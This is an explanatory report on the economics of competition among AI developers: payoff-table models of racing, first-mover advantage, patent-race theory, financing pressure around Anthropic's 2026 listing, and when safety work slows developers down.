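# The AI race: competitive pressure on innovation, automation and safety, and the trade-offs it forces

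## What an AI race is and the economic ideas it rests on

An AI race is a competition between developers of artificial intelligence in which arriving first, or staying ahead, brings much more than arriving second. A developer, or lab, is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. The prize is the extra profit or influence the leader gains. Racing can speed up invention, but it can also lead companies to accept risks they would avoid if no rival were close behind. Economists study this risk-taking with a small set of tools, most of them older than modern AI.

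The definition does not require a finish line. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a technological race as one in which the first company gets the largest reward, but adds that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead without ever reaching an end. This possibility is relevant to an objection in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), in which two law professors criticize American officials' talk of beating China. They argue that AI has no finish comparable to planting a flag on the Moon, and that a leader's discoveries leak so quickly that its progress may also speed up its rivals.

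A race can be perpetual, so it does not need a finish line. The point about leaks is more serious, because if a lead earns little, there is no race in the sense used here, only companies and governments that believe there is one. That belief may be enough to make them act as if they were racing, since a company acts on the prize it expects. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting benefit from reaching a capability before rivals, and they cite research in which latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers.

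### Ordinary competition and arms races

Competition becomes more of a race the more steeply the reward falls from first place to second. In ordinary product competition, the second-best seller still has a good business, and rivalry mostly helps the buyer. The AI industry has plenty of this kind of competition. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus model by 20 percent in September 2026, and that OpenAI had cut the price of one flagship model by a factor of five in July.

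A strong incentive to be first does not ruin safety by itself. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet drug safety has not collapsed. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability law and customers make those companies pay for more of the harm their failures cause.

An arms race is a contest between states. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which reserves the term for abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rival nations, meaning above 10 percent a year against a historical average of 4 to 5 percent. Military AI fell far short of that definition. One estimate put American defense spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defense budget. That figure is old, but the article also distinguishes AI competition from an arms race because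 private companies do most of the investing and most of their money does not go into weapons. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* likewise describes the creation of AI tools as largely a business competition.

The race between companies and the race between states are linked. Governments cite rivalry with other states as a reason not to restrain their own companies. States can also fall into a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make the others less secure.

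### Who is racing, and who decides

In December 2026 the main American competitors are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX earlier in the year. International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* also counts Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek release models that anyone can download, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that such open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report, counts 12 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between October 7 and November 18, and 44 since January.

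The rivals also own parts of one another. Google owns about 13.7 percent of Anthropic, so it recovers a little of any business it loses to Anthropic.

Executives make the most direct decisions. They divide staff and computing power between stronger models, safety work and paying customers, and they choose release dates. Anthropic warns in its stock market prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors.

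Investors decide what a lead is worth. On November 18, they bought Anthropic's shares at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI vs SpaceX IPO*. Martin observed in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026) that investors' reactions also put pressure on executives, citing a fall in AI stocks in the week after the heads of the leading labs called for a slowdown.

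Employers choose how much work to hand to AI, often considering what their competitors are doing. Unlike companies, governments can bind every developer at once. So far the American government has used this power little to control the speed of development. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits, but the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop.

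### Five economic ideas

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Failing brakes endanger pedestrians and other drivers, who never bought the car and cannot punish the maker by buying another brand. In an AI race, some of the externality falls on rival labs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a catastrophe that wipes out every lab's business, no matter which lab it starts in. With three equal labs, each counts only its own third of the industry's loss when it weighs the danger its speed adds.

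The *hazard* is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which makes the probability of catastrophe that year 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because the hazard in each month applies only if no catastrophe has already occurred. Since hazard adds up over time, going slower is not automatically safer. Delay gives safety researchers longer to learn, but it also lengthens exposure to each generation of models.

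*Discounting* means valuing a later gain less than the same gain now. At 3 percent a year, the rate Gan assumes, $100 billion that arrives in a year is worth about $97 billion today. Even a developer with no rivals loses this value by waiting, but the loss is fairly small. Such a developer would gain by waiting a year if the delay cut the chance of losing everything by more than three percentage points.

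An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own choice. For example, where everyone drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left is worse off. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best whatever the others do. Driving on the right is not one, because the same driver should keep left in Britain, where everyone else does. Cutting prices can be a dominant strategy for two neighboring shops, since a cut wins customers if the rival holds its price and keeps them if the rival cuts too. Both shops therefore cut their prices and end up with the same customers but less money.

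### Too little safety, compared with what?

Economists use two standards to judge whether developers spend too little on safety. The *coordinated benchmark* is the set of choices that would maximize the developers' joint payoff. The *social optimum* is the set of choices that would be best overall, counting the effects on people outside the industry as well.

An invented example shows how far apart these benchmarks can be. Suppose three developers would each lose $100 billion in a catastrophe, and everyone else together would lose $1,000 billion. One developer can take a precaution that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $1 billion to that developer, $3 billion to the three developers together and $13 billion to everybody. If it costs $2 billion, a developer acting alone skips it, although the three would gain by splitting the cost. If it costs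 $5 billion, even perfectly cooperative developers skip it, which meets the coordinated benchmark but falls short of the social optimum.

An agreement among the companies can close a gap like the $2 billion one. A gap like the $5 billion one closes only if the companies count other people's losses, either because something such as liability or regulation makes them or because they care about those losses anyway. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models companies that care only about profit, notes that slowing down would be easier to sustain if they took any of society's losses into account.

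The social optimum could be more or less cautious than Gan's coordinated benchmark, which leaves out both the losses of outsiders and the gains of customers. Outsiders' losses are a reason for caution, but customers' gains, such as those of a patient waiting for an AI-designed drug, may be a reason for speed. Coordination between companies also has a poor record on prices, because firms that agree to stop a price war raise their joint payoff at their customers' expense.

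Competition can lead firms to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally has this effect on the product makers, but the supplier may spend too little, judged by either profit or welfare, because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. Tsoy considers harms such as toxic output, malicious use and misinformation, not a catastrophe that ends the industry, so the result does not refute the worry about racing. It does mean that a claim of under-investment in safety needs to specify whether the benchmark is profit, welfare or something else.

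### Two developers, two games

Most arguments about the race start from a two-player payoff table. Developers A and B each choose to be careful or fast, and each cell shows A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. Being fast is better for A either way, so it is a dominant strategy, and the same holds for B. Both go fast and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The coordinated benchmark is the top left cell, where the payoffs add up to 6, and the only equilibrium is the bottom right, where they add up to 4. Promising to be careful does not help, because each developer gains by breaking the promise whether or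 not it expects the other to keep it.

Now lower the 4 to 2.5 and leave the rest alone.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A is fast** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A should still be fast if its rival is fast, but it now does better by being careful if its rival is careful, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2.5. Both sides being careful is now an equilibrium, as is both being fast, so the problem is whether each can trust the other to be careful. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, has this form.

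Let p be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. A earns an average of 3p + 1(1 − p) from care and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from speed, so care is better when p is above two thirds. With the payoffs in the original table, A earns an average of 1 + 2p from care and 2 + 2p from speed, so speed is better however much A trusts B.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) cautions readers of such tables to look only at the order of the payoffs. The order is enough to find the equilibria, but the two-thirds threshold also depends on their sizes, and it could be much lower or higher with other numbers in the same order.

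*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to AGI, defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the careful country still arrives first with probability x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the catastrophic risk. A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected prize and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is also an equilibrium for both countries to stay careful.

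For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 0.25 × 8 = 2, and two careful countries expect 6 each. If c is 1, a country that accelerates while the other stays careful expects 7, so it accelerates. If c is 3, it would expect only 5, so it stays careful, provided that it trusts the other to do the same.

The model assumes that c is incurred in full as soon as one country accelerates. Holding back therefore does not reduce c for a country whose rival is fast, so both countries accelerating remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. If the second country to accelerate added enough danger, holding back could be the better choice even against a fast rival.

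According to the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on the probability of losing control of the AI. Suppose losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. A side that builds while its rival holds back then breaks even at a 10 percent chance of losing control, because a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 cancels a 10 percent chance of losing 9. Below 10 percent the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. Two sides with the same technology can therefore face different games if they disagree about the danger.

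People in the industry usually use the first table, the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the label in July 2026 to labs whose employees had said that none could slow down alone, and Martin used it again in September. But the reluctance to slow down alone fits both tables equally well, since a careful developer with a fast rival gets 1 in each. The tables differ in whether a developer would still go fast if it were sure that its rivals would not. Martin describes the companies as unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. If they mean this, their position sounds more like the second table.

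Both tables simplify a good deal. There are more than two real developers, and they choose among many degrees of care, revise their choices month by month and often cannot see what their rivals are doing. The tables also leave out the public's payoff. The two shops in the price war face the same four numbers as the two developers, but their customers are glad of the outcome that the shops regret. The rest of this report depends on which table fits AI development, and that depends on how much a lead earns, how much speed a developer gives up by being careful, and how much of the harm from a catastrophe it expects to bear itself.

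## Why being first pays, and whether rivalry makes innovation too fast

A lead in AI earns little if rivals can match it within weeks. Four things might hold them back: data from users, better models inside the leading company, the cost to customers of switching, and easier access to capital and computing power. All four exist to some degree, but none has yet kept a well-funded follower out of the market.

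### Four possible sources of a lasting lead

People who use a model supply its developer with prompts, corrections and preferences. The developer can train on these, and the better model attracts more users. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, call this a data feedback loop and expect it to help most with specialized tasks and with unusual requests that developers cannot foresee. They also cite the economists Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the loop is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when additional data soon stops improving the model much.

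The industry's short history supports the doubters. Anthropic began selling access to Claude in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $17 billion, a yearly rate of $68 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that OpenAI was telling investors in October that its own yearly rate had reached $50 billion. The two companies may count revenue differently, but OpenAI's head start in user data did not stop Anthropic from catching up.

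A lab's unreleased models can also help it build the next ones, so being ahead might help a lab get further ahead. If this effect were already strong, the gap between leaders and followers should be growing. Yet open models still trail closed ones by only about four months on average. That average covers only released models, and developers sometimes hold their best ones back. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions that Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public. A company's lead can therefore be longer than outsiders can measure.

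Switching providers could become harder as AI agents learn a customer's habits, because a new provider's agent would have to learn them again. So far, many customers switch easily. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13 percent in April to more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there, which suggests that customers send bulk work to cheap models and keep paying for a better one where quality matters. Software developers can probably change models more easily than a bank that has built its procedures around one assistant. But consumers have switched too. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026), an essay by a technology executive who now researches the economics of AI, describes paying subscribers rushing from OpenAI to Anthropic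 in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

Capital might matter more than any of these, because the cost of training the best models rises so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. Investors have still had enough money for two giant AI offerings. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported before the listing that some analysts thought going public first could be decisive, since investors might not want to buy into two such offerings at once.

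Developers can also buy computing power from their rivals. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI division about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the cloud companies selling it computing power also have models of their own, which they could favor.

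### What a short lead is worth

The price of processing text fell 97 percent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak. Costs have also fallen, so low prices do not prove that leaders earn nothing. The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 44 percent in the second quarter. Most of the cost of training new models has to come out of that margin.

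More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. When a model sells for such a short time, a four-month lead covers much of its commercial life. The leader can earn a great deal during those months, but it has to win again with the next model. This is closer to the perpetual race that Askell and colleagues described than to a race with one large prize at the end.

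Some companies do expect one large prize. In its stock market filing, SpaceX put the market it hopes to serve at $28.5 trillion, about 80 percent of it in what it calls enterprise applications. Graylin points out that the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on software and information technology, and concludes that the rest must be the wages of office workers whom AI would replace. He doubts that the first lab to reach AGI will collect this money. He argues that cheaper models will be good enough for most work, so the savings will go to the businesses that use AI and then to their customers. He cites Cisco, which made the equipment behind the early internet, as a parallel. Cisco was right about the internet and its revenue kept growing, but its shares lost at least 86 percent of their value after March 2000 and did not regain their peak until December 2025.

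The argument is persuasive for routine work such as summarizing documents, but weaker for tasks where a slightly better model saves a day of an engineer's time. The spending on Vercel suggests that such tasks are a large part of the market by value. CNAS considers the eventual share of "good enough" AI highly uncertain. We can also infer little from today's market about a future in which AI does most AI research, when a four-month lead might be worth far more. SpaceX's figure suggests that some executives already expect an enormous prize, and that expectation is enough to keep them racing.

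### When an extra competitor adds less than it costs

Economists have long asked whether a large prize draws too much effort into a race. Suppose a research project costs 30 and has a 50% chance of producing an invention worth 100 to whoever wins the race for it. A lab working alone would earn 50 on average, or 20 after costs.

A second lab can start an independent project on the same terms. It has a 25 percent chance of being the only lab to succeed, which wins it 100. It also has a 25 percent chance of succeeding along with the first lab, and because each is then equally likely to be first, its expected prize in that case is 50. Overall it expects to win 25 + 12.5 = 37.5, which is more than the project's cost of 30, so it enters. But its entry raises the chance that at least one lab succeeds only from 50 to 75 percent, so it spends 30 to add 25 to the pair's expected prize. The remaining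 12.5 of its expected winnings comes from the first lab, an effect economists call *business stealing*.

The waste is greater if the labs use similar methods, as AI developers tend to, because the second lab is then less likely to succeed where the first fails. If the probability that both succeed rises to 0.35 and the probability that only the newcomer succeeds falls to 0.15, the newcomer expects 32.5 and still enters, although it now adds only 15.

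Patent-race models also include the time a discovery takes. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for its research at the start, and a bigger budget buys a higher rate of discovery. The first to succeed takes a prize V. The present value of a firm's expected winnings is V × h / (r + H), where h is the firm's own rate of discovery, H is the sum of all the firms' rates, and r is the discount rate.

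Suppose a lab is seeking a prize of 100, the discount rate is 5 percent a year and the lab makes the discovery at a rate of 0.5 a year (an average wait of two years). Alone, the lab has an expected present value of 50 / 0.55, or about 90.9. If an identical rival joins, each expects 50 / 1.05, or about 47.6, and together they expect 95.2. The rival would pay up to 47.6 to take part, but its entry only shortens the average wait from two years to one, which adds 4.3 to their combined expected value. Loury showed that for any given number of firms, each spends more than is efficient because it ignores the chance that a rival would soon have made the same discovery. Free entry can also bring in too many firms.

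In Loury's model, each firm spends less when it has more rivals, because its money is more likely to be wasted. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde reversed this result in 1980 by changing one assumption, so that firms pay for research month by month until one of them wins. A fast rival then shortens the time a firm has to pay and makes a slow pace less attractive, so each firm spends more when it has more competitors. AI developers partly fit both models, because they can change how much computing power they devote to research from month to month and they commit to much of their spending years ahead.

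Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980), treated the number of firms in an industry as a result of the economics of research. They found that an industry can spend too much on research and still achieve too little, because its firms duplicate one another's work. This may be true of competing AI labs that each train a similar model at great expense and publish less than they once did.

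### How customers' gains can reverse the verdict

The prize is only part of an invention's value. Customers usually gain more from a new product than they pay for it, and imitators learn from it for free. Labs don't collect these gains, so they ignore them when deciding whether to enter the race.

In the earlier example of the project that costs 30, suppose customers and imitators gain G if at least one lab succeeds. The second lab raises the chance of success by 0.25, so it adds 25 + 0.25G. This exceeds its cost of 30 if G is above 20. If G is 100, the second lab adds 50, so the entry that looked wasteful is worth well over its cost.

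With larger gains, the market has too few labs. A third lab would expect a third of 87.5, or about 29.2, which is less than 30, so it stays out. But its entry would have raised the chance of success by another 0.125, which is worth more than 30 to everyone together when G is above 140.

| Gain to customers and imitators | Efficient number of labs | Labs that enter |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 1 | 2 |
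| 20 to 140 | 2 | 2 |
| 140 to 380 | 3 | 2 |

Evidence from other industries suggests that gains of this kind are usually large. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, measured spillovers and business stealing among American companies. It distinguished companies that work on similar technology, and so learn from each other, from companies that sell to the same customers. It found evidence of business stealing, but the spillovers were larger, and society's return on research was at least twice the companies' own. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their advances since 1948.

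The steep fall in AI prices suggests that customers are keeping much of the gain here too. If AI were an ordinary technology, the best guess would be that rivalry makes its development too slow, or at least not much too fast. But that guess depends on G, and any harm to outsiders has to be subtracted from G. Suppose G is 100 before that subtraction, and a successful invention has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 10,000 to people outside the industry. The expected loss is 100, so the net gain is zero and society is again better off without the second lab. A small disagreement about the probability of disaster can therefore matter more than all the duplicated research studied in the patent-race literature.

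### Whether rivals make a company try harder

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has a weak incentive to innovate because its new product replaces its old one. A company that already earns 60 a year gains only 40 from an invention that earns 100, whereas a newcomer gains the full 100. Economists call this the *replacement effect*.

The answer changes if the newcomer is about to make the invention anyway. Suppose the two would then compete, leaving the old company with 20 and the newcomer with 60. By inventing first, the old company keeps 100 instead of 20, so the invention is worth 80 to it and only 60 to the newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this point in 1982. It describes frontier labs fairly well, because a lab has little reason to delay its next model to protect sales of the current one if rivals will take most of those sales within six months.

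Philippe Aghion and four co-authors combined such effects in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). When firms are neck and neck, tougher competition encourages each to innovate to get ahead of the others. A firm that lags behind may instead give up, because competition would keep its profits thin even if it caught up. As competition rises from a low level, the first effect should dominate and innovation should increase. At high levels the second effect should dominate and innovation should fall, so a graph of innovation against competition should look like an upside-down U.

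They found this shape in data on 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and treated thin profit margins as a sign of competition. The finding has not held up well in later studies. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship in American manufacturing, and suggested that the results differed because British firms had been closer to one another in technology. Juan Correa (2012) reanalyzed the British data and found a break in the early 1980s, about when the United States created a specialized court for patent appeals. Innovation rose with competition before the break, but he found no clear relationship after it.

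These studies count patents across whole industries, so they are a weak guide to a handful of labs that keep many of their methods secret. The mechanism behind the curve is more useful than the curve itself. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as neck-and-neck competitors since 2023, and Aghion's theory predicts the most effort when rivals are that close. A more distant follower might slow down or change its strategy, for instance by giving its models away.

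### How debt and share listings raise the cost of slowing down

Companies have put so much money into the AI race that its pace now affects the wider financial system. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI spending to exceed $7 trillion over five years. On November 26, 2026, the Bank of England estimated that the technology companies with the largest data centers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, over twice as much as in 2025. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), that is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank expects AI companies to need still more financing in 2027.

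The Bank put these companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, explains that this figure adds existing debt to promises such as leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not an estimate of losses. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". As an example of circular financing, Google owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing power and resells its models, so disappointing sales at Anthropic would hurt Google in several ways. The Bank warned that such arrangements could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*.

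Fixed bills give a company a reason to move fast when slower growth could leave it unable to pay them. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion of commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, which is roughly a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic's customers pay mostly by use while many of its costs are fixed, so growth below expectations could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. Shareholders of a company close to default also have a reason to favor risky plans, because they keep the gains if a plan works and share the losses with lenders if it fails.

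Anthropic is a long way from that point. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and that the share sale and private placements brought in over $100 billion more. Together these would cover next year's commitments about three times over. Later bills are larger. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that more than $450 billion is due by 2030, although Anthropic could cancel some of the contracts. The company therefore has enough money to slow down for months, but not to stop growing for years.

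A high share price creates a similar pressure without any debt. PitchBook calculated that a valuation of $965 billion made sense only if Anthropic's revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Revenue was running at $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow 50 to 60 percent a year for four years, and the listing valued the company about 50 percent higher still. Analysts are watching for obstacles to that growth, and one, in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, advised investors to look out for stronger safeguards that might slow product releases.

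Investors cannot simply order Anthropic to speed up. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The law also requires the company to weigh its public purpose against shareholders' profit. But investors can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise more capital.

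*Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's listing to 2027, citing its safety and alignment work. This suggests that he too sees some conflict between caution and a public listing. Waiting also helps OpenAI commercially, because it can first see how the market treats Anthropic. It has kept raising money privately in the meantime.

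The cost of slowing down depends heavily on whether rivals slow down as well. If every developer paused for three months and all of Anthropic's profits therefore arrived three months late, the company's value would fall by about 2.4 percent, or $35 billion on a valuation of $1.5 trillion. This assumes that investors discount future profits at 10 percent a year, and it leaves aside the rent on any idle computers. By comparison, Anthropic's shares fell by 13 percent from open to close on their first day of trading. A company that paused alone would risk much more, because after six months it would have only older models to sell, and such models now bring in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as promising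 less, because most of its measures for slowing down depend on the rest of the industry joining in.

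## When safety work slows a developer down and when it does not

A pause of several months is one of the precautions that slow a developer down most. Many others cause much less delay, and some make a model easier to sell. The argument that racing developers spend too little on safety assumes that care slows them down. In the payoff tables above, a developer gains by being fast because a careful one gives up part of the prize. If care did not slow developers down, that gain would disappear and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

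The *speed-safety trade-off* is the amount of speed or capability a developer gives up for a given reduction in risk. Suppose a lab can lower the chance of a serious accident from 3 percent to 2 percent by testing a finished model for another month. If better software could run the same tests in a week, the lab would give up about a quarter as much time for the same reduction in risk.

Some safety work improves the product, so a race encourages it. Customers want a model that follows instructions and does not invent facts, and training for these qualities can help more than making the model larger. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model on people's judgments of its answers. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

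Other safety work takes money but doesn't delay development. For example, a developer can pay outsiders who find ways around a released model's safeguards while its own engineers work on the next model. It may still spend too little on this because much of the benefit goes to other people, but that would be true even if it had no rivals.

The argument that racing discourages safety work applies to work that takes time or computing power, or that makes a system less capable. A month of testing can delay a release, and training on fewer documents about dangerous viruses may make a model less capable in biology. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving mode that works only on highways, which is easier to make safe than one that also handles city streets, but less useful.

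### When customers pay for safety

In Tsoy's model of one provider and several competing firms, safety work costs money and improves the product. The firms might be travel agencies that use the provider's language model to answer their customers. If an agency's chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty. Neither directly affects the provider.

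The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/N^β, where a is the cost that remains after perfect training, b is the extra cost of accidents with only the basic level of training, N is the amount of useful safety data from both sources, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the accident cost.

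The provider can charge more for a safer model because the model saves its customers money. Suppose a round of training would save each of ten agencies $100,000, none of it at a rival's expense, and the provider can bargain for half of the total, or $500,000 in extra fees. If the training costs $700,000, the provider skips it, although the industry as a whole would gain $300,000. The agencies would gain by paying the $200,000 difference together, but they don't because the provider negotiates with each of them separately.

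Individual firms have a stronger incentive to reduce accident costs than the industry as a whole. An agency with lower accident costs can win customers from its rivals, which is a gain for the agency but not for the industry. The same business-stealing effect leads labs to duplicate research, but here it leads to more safety. In Tsoy's equations, a firm values a cost saving (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times as much as the industry does, where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are.

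With three firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 1.67. If β is 1, investment rises with the square root of this factor, so safety is about 29 percent above the level that would maximize the industry's profit. It is still about 9 percent below the level that is best when consumers' gains from cheaper products are also counted. If the three products are very similar, with γ above about 0.78, safety exceeds that level too.

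This compares competing firms with a coordinated industry, so it does not mean that each additional competitor makes products safer. An extra firm reduces the others' sales, and each then invests less. But the provider has more reason to invest when it has more customers, because one round of training serves them all.

Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike, that accidents grow in proportion to use, and that AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful. The main economic model has a single provider, and Tsoy argues that adding others would lower fees without changing safety investment much, as long as firms find it costly to switch providers. Even with several providers, none would earn more by releasing an AI model first. The economic model therefore leaves out the trade-off between speed and safety,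 so its result does not rule out too little safety in a race.

The result also does not automatically extend to harms that customers do not bear. If a criminal uses an agency's chatbot to defraud a stranger, the loss counts toward b only if a court or regulator makes the agency pay, or bad publicity drives away its customers. When β is 1, a firm's desired level of safety grows with the square root of b, so a firm that pays for only 1 percent of the accident damage aims for a tenth of the safety training it would want if it paid for everything.

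Liability can make companies account for such losses. Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes on the cost. New liability gives both sides a reason to invest more, but it also reduces the profits that make investment worthwhile. Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

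Safety work done for customers can also protect other people. An AI agent that follows instructions reliably is less likely to delete a stranger's files by mistake, but it is also more useful to someone who instructs it to delete them.

### When cheaper compute makes developers safer

Jensen and colleagues model a race in which better performance can make safety harder to achieve. Each developer buys computing power, or compute, and divides it between performance and safety:

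p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A developer spends X_p of its compute on performance p and X_s on safety s. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each, and α and β measure how strongly each responds to extra compute. (This β is unrelated to Tsoy's.) Safety is expressed as odds, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of not causing a disaster. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version, a disaster caused by any developer destroys the prize and imposes a further loss on all of them.

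The parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. It could be zero or negative if only safe systems perform well in the market. Jensen and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars may fit this case, since few people would buy a fast but unsafe car.

Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a developer buys four times as much for both performance and safety. If α and β are both 0.5, performance doubles, and the extra safety compute would double the odds of safety if performance stayed the same. The table shows the results for a developer that starts with safety odds of 9, including the effect of higher performance.

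| θ | New odds of safety | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.7 | 93 percent |
| 1 | 9 | 90 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 82 percent |

For identical developers, cheaper compute increases safety if θ is below α/β and reduces it if θ is above α/β. A developer facing a high θ could compensate by spending a larger share of its compute on safety, but performance wins the prize. Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when they calculated the equilibrium with developers free to change how they divided their compute.

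The threshold also explains why more expensive compute can improve safety. If every developer buys less compute, their chances of winning stay the same, but their systems are weaker and, when θ is high, much easier to make safe.

Unless θ is low, a small discount for a single developer can make a disaster more likely, because it encourages that developer to compete harder on performance. A very large discount makes a disaster unlikely, because the rivals can barely compete and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes that winning brings a fixed reward. A developer that also values performance for its own sake might keep improving it after its rivals had fallen behind.

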